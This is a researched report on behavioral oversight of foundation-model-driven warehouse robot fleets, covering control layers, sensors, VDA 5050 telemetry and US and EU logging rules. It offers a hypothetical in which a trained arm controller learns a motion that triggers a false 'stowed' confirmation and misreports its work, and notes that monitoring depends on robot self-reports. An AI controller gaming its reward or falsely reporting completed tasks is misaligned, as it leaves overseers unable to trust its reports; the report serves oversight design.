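# Behavioral Oversight of Warehouse and Logistics Robot Fleets Run by Foundation Models

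## How a warehouse robot fleet is controlled, and where learned models come in

A warehouse robot fleet is a group of machines that move, store, pick and sort goods under shared software. Sometimes a couple of thousand of them work on one floor. Most carry things, including automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which follow fixed paths, and autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), which plan their own way around people and obstacles. Arms that grasp single items or parcels form a much smaller group. For decades engineers wrote the rules for all these machines by hand. More recently, operators have begun to add foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example, but developers now also train foundation models on camera images, robot traffic records and robot movements.

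Behavioral oversight of a fleet means watching what the robots do while they work and being able to correct or stop them. It is separate from testing before use, and a robot that passed its tests can still go wrong in a working warehouse. What an overseer can see depends a good deal on where the learned model sits in the control software. If the model only predicts traffic, ordinary programs make the later decisions and an engineer can read their code, but there is much less to read if the model moves an arm directly.

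### One order, from software to motor

Suppose a customer orders a bottle of shampoo. The order goes first to the warehouse management software, which tracks what the building holds, where each item is, and when each order has to leave. The location record matters a great deal at Amazon because the company spreads goods over its shelves more or less at random. This makes it less likely that several workstations will need the same shelf at once, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business site's long article on Amazon's robots. The software turns the order into a request to bring a particular item to a particular station. This layer is traditionally database and scheduling code.

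Learned models have started to appear beside it as advisers to staff. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes managers in these buildings watching dozens of dashboards. Amazon built Project Eluna to reduce that number. Eluna uses past and live data from a building to answer questions such as where to shift people to avoid a bottleneck, and a manager decides whether to follow its recommendations. Amazon planned a first pilot in Tennessee for the 2025 holiday season.

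The shampoo sits in a pod, Amazon's name for a movable shelving unit. The fleet manager, the central software that assigns tasks and routes to many robots, chooses which robot fetches the pod and which route it takes. Amazon's Hercules robots, which can lift 1,250 pounds (about 567 kilograms), drive under a pod, raise it and carry it to a workstation. The trade site BTW Media notes that these robots follow a structured grid. This makes them more like guided vehicles than free-roaming robots.

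The hard part of routing two thousand robots over a grid is ensuring that no two need the same cell at the same moment. Researchers call this problem multi-agent pathfinding. One classic method, prioritized planning, ranks the robots and plans their routes one at a time, each avoiding the routes already fixed. Another, conflict-based search, plans every robot as if it were alone, looks for a collision, and replans with one of the colliding robots barred from that cell at that moment. *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics' paper on its traffic models, reports that hand-written methods like these were the most successful until recently. They often do well on abstract robots but struggle to scale once the robots have realistic dynamics. Since 2024, several research groups have combined search with learning, using a trained model to suggest promising moves and a conventional search to build the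 plan.

A policy on board the robot turns what it senses into its next action. The policy can be a list of written rules or a trained network. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* points out that Amazon knows exactly which algorithms its mobile robots run. A robot on one of Amazon's storage floors can only go forward some number of cells, rotate by 90 or 180 degrees, load, unload, or wait. An arm has far more options because it can approach an item from many directions, press on it at many points, and push neighboring items aside.

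When the pod arrives, a person usually takes the shampoo out, but some requests go to Vulcan, an Amazon robot with a sense of touch that picks items from pods and stows items in them. According to Huxiu's summary of a paper by the Vulcan picking team, Amazon's existing software selects requests that suit the robot and sends them to it with data about the item. After the attempt, the robot's software reports success or failure. In early 2025, Vulcan's software could not find a workable pick for nearly a fifth of requests, a figure that includes trouble with the elastic bands across the compartments. When this happens, the system releases the pod and reassigns the request to a staffed station. A mobile robot then has to carry the pod there, and the researchers warned that such trips could add to congestion on the warehouse floor.

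Once someone has packed the shampoo, an arm such as Robin lifts the package off a pile on a conveyor and sets it on a mobile robot. That robot drives to the chute for the right destination and ejects the package with its own small conveyor belt.

Motor control is the layer below every policy. Many times a second, a motor controller compares the measured position or speed of a wheel or joint with its target and adjusts the drive to reduce the difference. This is standard feedback control, and engineers can work out much of its behavior in advance. Even when a learned model sets the joint targets, the innermost control loop is usually conventional.

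A separate stop system can halt the robot regardless of what the other layers command. Its parts are safety-rated, meaning the manufacturer builds and certifies them to a stated reliability. Engineers have mostly kept learned models out of this system because it is hard to show that a large neural network meets a stated reliability. The stop system can keep a robot from hitting someone, but it has no information about whether the robot is carrying the right pod.

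As they work, the robots send the fleet software telemetry on their position, load, errors and battery level. Overseers rely largely on this telemetry. Amazon has also used movement records from hundreds of thousands of robots as training data.

### Four uses of learned models

Among the uses of learned models, traffic forecasting draws on the largest fleet. Amazon's DeepFleet models treat a warehouse floor as a graph, with locations as points and permitted moves as the lines between them. Each robot's state consists of its position, heading, goal and whether it carries a load. The models use recent states and actions across the floor to predict the next steps. Amazon compared four designs. The best overall takes the recent history of one robot, together with the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest grid cells and 100 nearest objects, and predicts that robot's next action. A fixed rule then updates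 the map, and the new state becomes the input for the next prediction. In the evaluation, the researchers ran this loop 60 seconds into the future.

Amazon trains a network to predict its robots' behavior because a trained model produces a rough answer quickly. The company already has the robots' algorithms, but according to Amazon Science, using them to simulate a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, and the fleet already spends all its available computation time on improving its plans.

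Published accounts differ on how much DeepFleet steers the robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that the model would coordinate the fleet's movements and improve travel time by 10%. An Amazon Science article repeats the 10% figure and describes the models as already helping to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but it closes by calling congestion prediction the initial use and task assignment a longer-term goal. In the technical paper, the researchers "eventually hope" for applications beyond simulation. The cautious reading is that DeepFleet supplies forecasts to a planner that engineers wrote. If so, a bad forecast wastes time, but the route still comes from code that someone can inspect.

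With grasp scoring, the model's output starts to determine physical actions. Robin uses suction to pick packages one by one from a heap. Its engineers first tried rules based on features such as size and height, but they kept finding exceptions. For example, a big package may lie under a small one, and the highest point in a heap may be the corner of something buried. They then trained a model on records of grasps from production to estimate the probability that each possible grasp will succeed. The robot tries the more promising grasps first. Such a system is fairly easy to audit, because engineers can log the scores with the outcomes and check whether, for instance, grasps scored at 95% succeed only 80% of the time.

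Foundation models are now used at the same point in the chain. Dresser, the Amazon executive in charge of robotics, said in October 2026 that the company uses them to help Sparrow, an arm that handles individual goods before packing, cope with the variety of products. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, sells a model called PRIME-1. MHL News' *AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots* says PRIME-1 has a single trained core that engineers can adapt to 3D perception, package picking and quality control. Ambi pre-trained it on more than 20 million images of picking, placing and packing. The model applies what it has learned about images and grasps, while conventional software can still carry out the motion.

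Interpreting instructions is newer, and the main example is not yet in use in a working warehouse. The original Proteus, an Amazon AMR, moves carts weighing close to 400 kilograms. Amazon says it works only in the dock areas of 25 fulfillment centers in the United States. In June 2026 the company presented a new version that takes orders in plain language and can work anywhere on a site where goods need moving. That version was then in pilot tests in Amazon's laboratories and not yet shipping (The Next Web, *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027*, 2026). Amazon planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

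Dresser said of the new robot, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." A fleet manager has traditionally decided priority and route, so the change could affect much more than the interface. Amazon's announcement leaves out how the software turns a sentence into a task and what, if anything, checks the result before the robot sets off. A check would matter because, if the software misreads an instruction, the robot may complete the wrong job at normal speed, with a healthy battery and no error code.

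The last use, driving the joints directly, removes most of the intermediate steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes VLAs as mapping observations straight to motor commands, with no explicit understanding of what happens next. It contrasts them with newer "world action models", which also generate the camera images that the robot should see next. One of these, NVIDIA's DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The predicted images could also help an overseer, because a program can compare them with what the camera then records. A plain VLA doesn't produce predicted images, a list of scored grasps or a written route unless its developers add them.

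Developers disagree on how close these models are to commercial work. Generalist AI, a robotics company, believes that its GEN-1 is the first general model for physical tasks to reach commercial viability "across a broad range of tasks", using about an hour of robot data for each result. The Robot Report, a trade publication, relayed a narrower claim from the company, that some tasks are starting to reach the level needed for commercial use. Generalist had conceded that its previous model, GEN-0, was not good enough for commercial use. Ambi Robotics has concluded that the success rates developers publish for general robot models are well below what industrial automation needs. Ambi sells a more specialized product and stands to benefit from that conclusion, but it also draws on more than 200,000 hours of its own robots' work with real parcels. AWS names one company, Telexistence, that already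 deploys VLAs, but its robots work in convenience stores.

### What was in operation in late 2026

Amazon supplies most of the public figures. It says it makes and operates more mobile robots than any other company, and when it announced its millionth robot in 2025, its network covered more than 300 facilities. The robot total is a poor guide to the use of learned control because it combines machines with very different jobs. In an interview that Ars Technica published on October 12, 2026, Scott Dresser said that most of the robots move and transport things, and that only thousands are arms that grasp goods or packages directly, as Huxiu reported. If that means fewer than ten thousand, arms make up under 1% of the fleet. Before the millionth robot, Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, gave a similar split on an Amazon page, citing more than 750,000 mobile robots and "thousands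 of other robotic systems."

Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026, and Dresser expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Fortune (2025) found Vulcan active in only a couple of facilities, where it handled the top and bottom shelves of each pod and people handled the rest. By June 2026, Amazon was using it in Hamburg as well as in Spokane, Washington, where the company first developed it.

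Growth has not been steady, either. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that combined three robotic stations into one. Amazon credited AI and simulation with taking it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. At a test site in South Carolina, it could handle about 75% of the types of items that Amazon stores. In a note added to Greenawalt's article on February 25, 2026, Amazon said, without giving a reason, that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations but would use the underlying technology elsewhere. Deployment counts based on launch announcements may therefore include systems that are no longer in use.

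Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik agreed on a plan to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that expanded trials will begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes. A first deployment in North America should follow late that year. The larger rollout depends on whether the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

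*Humanoid Robotics*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IML, draws on a survey of nearly 100 participants, eleven expert interviews and a review of 80 humanoid systems. It found no humanoids in full-scale productive use in logistics, only pilots and tests. Of the companies surveyed, 65% already used robots of some kind. Over 40% expected productive humanoids within four years, and 80% within ten.

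Very few warehouse fleets, then, are likely to run end to end on a foundation model, where one network turns camera images into movements. None of the large deployments described here is confirmed to do so. Amazon's mobile robots run on known algorithms alongside learned forecasts, its arms use learned models for parts of the job, and the humanoids are still in trials. Most of what operators know about monitoring fleets comes from robots whose controllers people wrote at least in part, so applying that experience to VLAs involves some guesswork.

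### What oversight looks for

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a policy's actions as it runs and raises an alarm when they seem to be going wrong. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal episodes that it flags as abnormal. In an intervention, a person takes over, corrects or restarts a robot. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

A common-mode failure is one fault that appears in many robots at once because they share a model, an update or a sensor type. Ordinary software can also fail this way, as when one bad update stops a whole fleet. Foundation models add a less obvious version. If one trained core supports both picking parcels and checking the results, as PRIME-1's design allows, an object that the picking system misperceives may also pass inspection. This is an inference from the design and is not based on any such failure at Ambi.

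Most problems in a warehouse are plain failures, in which a robot tries to do what its operators want but does not succeed. Alignment-relevant behavior, by contrast, is conduct in which a controller pursues something other than what its operators intend, misreports what it did, or resists correction.

Suppose a robot arm drops a parcel on the floor while trying to stow it in a compartment. The sensors register that the gripper and the compartment are both empty, the robot reports a failed stow, and a worker comes to pick the parcel up. The robot has failed at its task, but oversight has worked. If the robot instead reports the parcel as stowed, no alarm goes off, no worker comes, and the inventory stays wrong until somebody needs the parcel.

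An ordinary fault could cause that false report, such as a smeared camera lens that a technician can clean. The report becomes relevant to alignment when the controller causes it. Suppose developers rewarded the controller in training for every confirmed stow, and it learned a movement that triggers the confirmation whether or not the parcel is inside. Every arm running the same policy would have this behavior, which would raise the success rate that managers use to judge the system. The fleet's records look the same in both cases, with the parcel marked as stowed, until someone checks the compartment by other means.

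## What the sensors cover and what the fleet software records

A robot's false report that it stowed an item can be discovered only if another source of data covers the compartment and someone keeps that data. Warehouse robots and the buildings around them have many sensors, but engineers chose most of them for a single job. A laser scanner near the floor stops the robot before it runs into someone, a camera on the arm finds a spot for the suction cup, and a barcode reader registers passing parcels. Manufacturers document fairly exactly what these devices can detect, but publish much less about which readings leave the robot and how long they are stored.

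### Laser scanners and the protective stop

Transport robots that share a floor with people usually rely on a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam of light across a plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. Engineers mark out a protective field in that plane, ahead of the robot. When something enters the field, the scanner switches off its output signals and the robot brakes, which is called a protective stop. The signals come in pairs, and SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) requires the machine to go into a safe state if either one switches off. A fault in the scanner also switches off the signals and stops the robot.

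SICK, a German sensor manufacturer, limits the scan plane on vehicles to a height of 200 mm, because at that height the scanner still detects people who are lying down, as well as the legs of people who are standing. The scanner does not classify what it detects, so a table leg or a dropped box also stops the robot. This lets engineers work out the scanner's behavior in advance.

The faster a robot drives, the farther ahead the field must reach. MiR (2024), a maker of AMRs, gives a top speed of 2 m/s for a model that carries up to 250 kg. Suppose, for illustration, that at this speed the scanner and controls together take 0.2 seconds to react, and that the brakes then slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. The robot covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m before it begins to brake. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.0 m, so it needs 0.4 +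 2.0 = 2.4 m to stop. At half the speed, it would need only 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m.

The field has to be longer than that. SICK adds a fixed 65 mm, another 150 mm for vehicles that sit close to the floor, and 350 mm if there is a retroreflector (a surface that sends light straight back) within 6 m of the field. The 150 mm protects feet, because the scanner detects a person above the foot and the toes stick out further. All three additions bring the field in the example to almost 3 m, before any allowance for worn brakes. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied mistakes in sizing these fields on transport vehicles. It found that scanners measure very imprecisely at the fringes and concluded that engineers must include the manufacturer's additions.

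The calculation deliberately leaves out the person's movement because SICK assumes that people notice the vehicle and stand still. For fixed machines, SICK assumes in the same manual that people approach at 1.6 m/s. If someone walked toward the robot in the example at that speed without looking up, and the field reached exactly 2.4 m, the two would collide about 0.7 seconds after the alarm, with the robot still moving at roughly 1.5 m/s.

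Engineers usually define several fields and have the robot switch between them according to its speed, because a long field would stop a slow robot needlessly. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) specifies two independently wired signal sources for this, such as two encoders that count wheel rotations. In many cases the switching has to reach performance level d (PL d), a reliability grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The grade applies to the function as engineers specified it, so it doesn't show whether they made the fields long enough.

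Much of what a robot can hit in a warehouse is above or below the scanner's plane. MiR's *General safety precautions*, written for a robot that carries pallets, contains a long list of things the robot cannot reliably detect:

- forklift forks and empty pallets;
- overhangs above the height of the scanner;
- walls made of glass or reflective material;
- floor voids such as descending stairs, loading docks and open pits.

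MiR warns that the robot may drive over people's feet, or into a ladder with someone standing on it. Hands are at risk between the robot and a pallet during pickup, and under the load as the robot lowers it. The pallet can hide a hand from most viewpoints, and a hand at that height may never cross the scanner's plane. Within the plane, according to SICK, obstacles cast shadows that the scanner cannot monitor, and a mirror-like object inside the field can blank out part of it.

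To dock at a pallet, the robot has to drive up to something solid, so it mutes (switches off) its protective fields. MiR tells sites to mark the docking area with tape and instruct staff to keep out. Muting also lets the robot use narrower corridors. The 250 kg model needs a corridor 1,450 mm wide in its standard safety configuration, but 900 mm is enough with muted fields and a slimmer outline.

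Operators can also draw forbidden zones on the robot's map. MiR says nobody should rely on these zones for safety and recommends bollards, because a robot that has misjudged its position can drive into a forbidden zone.

### Cameras, touch and barcodes

MiR's robot can detect obstacles above and below the scanner's plane only with its 3D cameras and proximity sensors, which are not safety-rated. Changing the camera filter settings can affect how well the robot detects obstacles, so MiR asks operators to test it again afterward.

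Other manufacturers rely more on cameras. *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, a Stacker article produced by a publication of the cloud company Nebius, cites Kane Edwards of Locus Robotics, which makes AMRs for picking. He called raised forks and elevated operator compartments a common blind spot and said that object recognition on Locus's Origin robot covers it. This is a vendor's claim, given without a detection rate. If it is right, the learned part of the system can detect a raised fork, but perhaps nothing else on the robot can. In that case, no certified device would intervene when the model fails to recognize one.

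Depth cameras on robot arms do finer work. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* describes a picking tool with a built-in camera that projects an infrared pattern onto the items and calculates depth from it. While the arm pulls an item out, the camera takes ten low-resolution images per second to check whether the other items in the compartment have shifted. The stowing version instead uses three pairs of cameras on a tower. Neither arrangement can see behind the front row of items, and the elastic bands across each compartment obstruct the view. Vulcan's picking software has separate categories for items that lie under others and items that others block.

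Vulcan's tools also measure force and torque along six axes, so the arm can back off when it presses too hard. Aaron Parness, who leads the project, contrasts this with traditional industrial arms, which rely on vision and joint position and are meant to avoid contact. A force reading shows that the tool has met resistance, but not whether it has hit a shoebox or a person's forearm, and a sensor in the tool doesn't register a bump against the robot's elbow. Vulcan's picker also tracks suction pressure, which indicates that it has a firm hold but not that it has the right item.

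Joint encoders are the most precise of these sensors but cover the least. They measure how far a joint or wheel has turned, and software uses this to calculate the gripper's position or how far the robot has rolled. An arm that makes a stowing motion with an empty gripper can produce almost the same readings as one that stows a parcel. When a wheel slips, the software still counts its rotation as travel.

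Fixed cameras are more promising for oversight because they are part of the building, and a robot's controller normally has no influence over them. Amazon's fulfillment centers already photograph the pods, and the software that selects requests for Vulcan uses these images. A photograph taken after a stow could help confirm that the stow succeeded, but it shows the front of the compartment through semi-transparent bands, and a small item may have slipped behind a large one.

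Barcodes establish identity, which the other sensors mostly don't. A scan shows which label passed which reader and when, but what happened between scans has to be inferred. Vulcan's picking algorithm doesn't use a scan at the moment of picking. It compares the camera image with sample pictures of the product from other operations in the building, using a model that engineers trained on pairs of images to tell whether two images match. If it confuses two products in similar packaging, the software will record the wrong item as the right one, and only a later scan or the customer would reveal the mistake.

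### Stopping a robot that balances

A protective stop relies on a robot staying where it is without drive power, which wheeled robots do but two-legged humanoids don't. "They are balancing all the time — which means they could fall," said Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, in the Stacker article. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman of Vecna Robotics, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, points out that a humanoid can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg) and will fall wherever it is when the battery runs out. Cutting the power stops a humanoid from walking toward a worker, but the robot can still hit anyone within about its own height when it topples.

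*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' account of its safety work, reports that the third-generation Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller. Stopping when a signal is lost is ordinary good practice for a wheeled machine.

The next design added a dedicated onboard safety computer, which meets PL d and can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The design also introduced a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately.

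The robot must still stay upright during those last moments under power, so the stop is hard to separate from the rest of the control software. According to Stacker, Agility trains a whole-body control model in simulation to cope with bumps and pushes. If the same model keeps Digit balanced during a stop, then a safe stop depends partly on a learned controller, even when a certified computer triggers it. Agility did not consider the stop sufficient to protect people nearby, and it kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

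On September 15, 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a robot that is supposed to work without barriers. It uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Sitting is a sensible answer to the falling problem because little happens if a seated robot loses power. Agility also has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure.

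The larger change is in how the robot detects that it must stop. Agility says that Digit 5 will run its "safe human detection functions" on a computing platform from NVIDIA, which advertises the platform with the line "AI-driven safety is the key." This puts learned perception into the safety function, where engineers have mostly avoided using it. A laser field responds to any object, but Digit 5 has to recognize that the object is a person. It may do this very well, and its cameras can capture a whole body, while a scanner detects only the shins. But Digit 5 has no field record yet. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* put the first customer deliveries in December 2026, with wider deployment to follow once Agility has gathered operational and safety data. Bloomberg's report adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable around people than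 wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk.

### The state message

Protective stops happen on the robot, which reports them to the fleet manager through telemetry. VDA 5050 shows how much information the fleet manager receives. It is an open interface that lets one fleet manager direct robots from different manufacturers, developed by the German automotive association VDA and the engineering association VDMA. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out the current version, 3.0.0. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and VDA states that it should not be used as a safety standard. It covers transport robots, not arms bolted to the floor.

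The interface centers on the state message, which each robot sends repeatedly while it works. The table below groups the message's fields and lists beside them the related information for which VDA defines no field.

| Part of the message | What the robot sends | No defined field for |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Message number, time, protocol version, manufacturer, serial number | Version of the model or policy in control |
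| Order and route | Order number and update, last node reached, nodes and edges still ahead, distance since the last node, planned path, expected arrival times at nearby points, request for more route | Routes the robot considered and dropped |
| Maps and zones | Maps and zone sets stored on the robot, and which of them are active | Camera frames or scanner data of the surroundings |
| Position and motion | Coordinates, heading, whether the robot knows where it is, speed, driving or not, paused or not | Confirmation of the position from outside the robot |
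| Loads | Identity, type, place on the robot, dimensions, weight | Pictures of the load, or its condition |
| Actions | Status of each action, from waiting to finished or failed, with a short result | The model's reasoning, actions it rejected, evidence for the status |
| Requests | Permissions the robot wants for zones or detours, and whether it has them | Why it wants them |
| Power | Charge, voltage, current, battery health, charging or not, range | |
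| Operating mode | Automatic, semi-automatic, intervened, manual, startup, service, teach-in | Who intervened and for what reason |
| Errors and information | Error type, level, references, description and hint, plus free-form notes | Faults that the robot's software did not notice |
| Safety state | Type of emergency stop, whether something violates the protective field | What entered the field, and how close it came |

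This is a detailed record for running a fleet. A supervisor can see, for example, that robot 0417 is carrying a pallet to a certain station, has 62% charge left and has stopped because something is in its way. In April, VDA (2026) announced that under version 3.0, robots that plan their own routes can now share their planned paths, and the fleet manager can define zones they may enter only with permission. An overseer can compare a robot's planned path with its actual movement.

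The record is weaker for checking a robot's honesty, because nearly every value in it comes from the robot. A pick counts as finished when the load has entered the robot and the robot reports its new load. The robot's own motion software checks whether it is inside its permitted corridor and sends an error if it isn't. If its position estimate is off by a meter, the robot can leave the corridor without triggering the error. VDA provides a flag for a robot that has lost its position, but the robot must detect the loss before it can set the flag.

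The final status can also omit human help. If an action fails but the robot could try again, the action enters the "retriable" state and waits. An operator may then fix the problem by hand, and the action changes to "finished", the same status as an unaided success. Someone who kept the full sequence of messages could reconstruct what happened, but a table of final results would count the action as a normal success.

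The sequence of state messages may have gaps, because robots send them on a best-effort basis to save network traffic, and nothing resends a lost message. The messages are numbered in order, so software can detect that some are missing. If the connection drops, the robot carries on to the last point that the fleet manager released. The robot clears the current order's list of actions when it accepts the next order, so anyone who wants a history has to save the messages as they arrive.

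The safety state consists of two values. One gives the type of emergency stop, and the other is true or false depending on whether something is in the protective field. These values are not enough to identify a near miss, because a worker who jumps out of the way and a strip of plastic wrap on the floor both produce "true". An analyst who also had the robot's speed and position at that moment could pick out the stops that deserve a closer look, but would need images to find out what the robot stopped for.

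VDA records the software version outside the state message, in a separate message called the factsheet. The factsheet lists a robot's hardware and software versions, and the fleet manager can request it at any time. Manufacturers could add a neural network's version to the list, but they are not required to. After a common-mode failure, an investigator would look up this version early, because every robot running the same model at the time might share the fault. The investigator would have to match old factsheets with old state messages by serial number and time, assuming someone had stored both.

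Manufacturers can also put whatever they like in the free-form notes, including a model's confidence or a line about why it chose a route. The fleet manager may use these notes only for display and debugging, never for decisions. Choices that the robot didn't carry out are mostly invisible, except that a robot may ask traffic control for permission to take several alternative paths through the same zone. The fleet manager then briefly has a list of paths acceptable to the robot, but the list doesn't include anything the policy discarded before the request.

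### Camera images and policy data

VDA 5050 defines messages and leaves storing them to the fleet operator. It includes a command that tells a robot to create and store a log report. The robot replies with the log's name, or reports a failure if, for example, it has run out of space. The standard does not define what the log must contain, so two robots from different manufacturers could both comply, one by storing hours of sensor data and the other by storing a short list of error codes.

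Vendors publish only patchy information about images, and all of it is self-reported. Amazon Science reports that Vulcan's camera takes ten pictures per second during a pick, but not how long the pictures are kept or whether they leave the workstation. Amazon must keep some product pictures, since its matching software needs samples from other operations for comparison. Agility Robotics writes that a company should monitor its AI models after deployment to catch underperformance, unforeseen conditions and drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. Such monitoring seems to require data from customers' sites, but Agility does not specify data types, upload rules or storage times in its account. Claims Journal reports that the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026, but this figure does not show what Digit recorded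 during those hours. Edwards, of Locus, describes robots sharing their intended routes, which are small files, through the company's fleet platform, but he does not mention camera images.

Some developers collect images on a large scale, as Ambi Robotics did to train its parcel model, but a training set is a poor substitute for an audit record. Developers pick examples that help the model learn, and they have little reason to keep the exact time, the robot's serial number or the model version with each image. An investigator who wants to know why an arm dropped a particular parcel needs those details, as well as the routine images that a training team might discard.

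A useful record of a learned controller would contain the images it received, the model version, the action it chose and the alternatives it ranked lower. For some robots, recording the alternatives would take almost no extra computation or storage. Vulcan's picker already ranks candidate surfaces for the suction cup and tries another if the first attempt fails, so a list of rejected options exists briefly on the machine, and it is tiny compared with video.

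### The argument for an independent safety layer

An operator might reply that none of this matters much for people's safety, and Bearman makes that case in EHS Today. AI can choose the route, he argues, but the system that stops the robot has to follow fixed, verifiable rules and work even when the navigation software misreads its surroundings or fails. It should monitor proximity and speed without relying on the navigation model's interpretation. Preferred Robotics, a Japanese manufacturer, applies a similar separation to its delivery robot Kachaka, in which AI handles perception and conventional, predictable software determines movements.

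The argument also implies that the learned controller's intentions don't affect whether the robot injures someone. A navigation model might fail to detect a worker, have a software bug, or actually be trying to run the worker over. In each case it can only send commands to the motors, and the safety layer overrides those commands once the worker's legs are in the protective field. Nobody has to understand or trust the network. This is the best assurance available for a fleet run by foundation models because it stays valid when developers replace the model.

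This protection depends on the safety layer being independent of the controller. A controller that could mute the protective field, or select a shorter one, could bypass the layer. This is why SICK requires the parts that switch fields to meet the same safety level as the stop itself, and requires two independent signals for any switching that depends on position. Some designs separate the two less. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a set of workshop slides with a hazard analysis of an AI-based AMR, starts from a robot whose safety logic is a yes-or-no proximity check inside the navigation controller, next to the neural network that handles perception. If the check gets its distances from that network, it will also miss anyone the network fails to detect.

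The slides also contain a speed rule that a laser field can't enforce alone, because the robot has to know that an object is a person. The robot must drive no faster than 1 m/s within 2 m of a human, and no faster than 0.5 m/s within 1 m. To slow down in time, the robot from the stopping example would have to detect the person 3.9 m away. Bearman holds that nobody can fully predict how an AI-based safety system will behave in unusual situations, so it has no true fail-safe. Agility and NVIDIA, by contrast, are betting that learned perception can become reliable enough to certify, and Agility accepts that this requires measured failure rates and continued monitoring after the sale. The simple scanner is more predictable, but the camera system may detect hands, ladders and raised forks that the scanner misses. Early Digit 5 deployments could supply some of the first data on which of them prevents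 more injuries.

Even a perfectly independent safety layer covers only the harms its designers had in mind. Bearman gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at a New Jersey fulfillment center in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to the hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but the safety system did not take the cargo into account. Nobody was in the robot's way, so the accident did not involve a failure to stop.

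The layer does not protect against work that is wrong or falsely reported. Suppose a language model misreads a supervisor's instruction and sends forty pallets of medicine to an unrefrigerated dock. The robots receive the instruction as nodes, edges and actions, and carry it out without error. The state messages contain forty finished orders, no errors and no field violations. If the controller instead reports deliveries that never took place, the messages may look the same. The laser scanners work as specified in both cases, and the first reliable sign of trouble would come from a barcode scan at the dock, a building camera, or a person who looks for the pallets.

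## What laws and safety standards require operators to log and report

Most of the relevant rules are aimed at injuries to people or unsafe products. If forty pallets of medicine spoil on the wrong dock, the operator is accountable to its customer, but American workplace-safety law doesn't require it to report the loss. In the United States, employers must do the recording and reporting, while the newest logging duties in the European Union (EU) apply to manufacturers and begin in January 2027.

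### The United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page. It refers employers to general standards, such as those on machine guarding and on locking out a machine's power during maintenance.

OSHA's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires employers to report a work-related death within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye, or a hospitalization within 24 hours. OSHA's *A summary of the Fatality and Severe Injury and Illness Reporting Requirements* adds that a death must be reported only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and a hospitalization only if it occurs within 24 hours. If a robot knocks a worker down on Monday morning and she is hospitalized on Wednesday, the employer doesn't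 have to report the hospitalization.

Hospitalization here means formal admission for care or treatment. The hospital visits after the bear-repellent accident would not have triggered a report by themselves.

Employers must log less serious injuries, mainly those that lead to days away from work, restricted work, or medical treatment beyond first aid. They have seven days to make each entry and must keep the log for five years. OSHA's *29 CFR part 1904, Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2018) partly exempts employers with ten or fewer employees, and those in certain industries, from keeping the log, but they must still report severe injuries.

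None of these duties depends on whether a robot was involved or which model controlled it. If a robot keeps driving after someone presses the stop button and nobody is hurt, the employer has no injury to log. OSHA can still penalize an employer for tolerating a recognized serious hazard, but only if it finds out about the hazard.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU regulates robots as products under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. Robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before then can stay in use, so the new logging rules will reach existing fleets only gradually. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Amazon would have a manufacturer's duties for the robots it builds and uses in Europe, while a warehouse that buys its robots would not.

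The regulation contains several recording duties for manufacturers to build into their machines:

- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. It must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- A tracing log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software that someone uploads after the machine goes on sale. It must remain available for five years after each upload.
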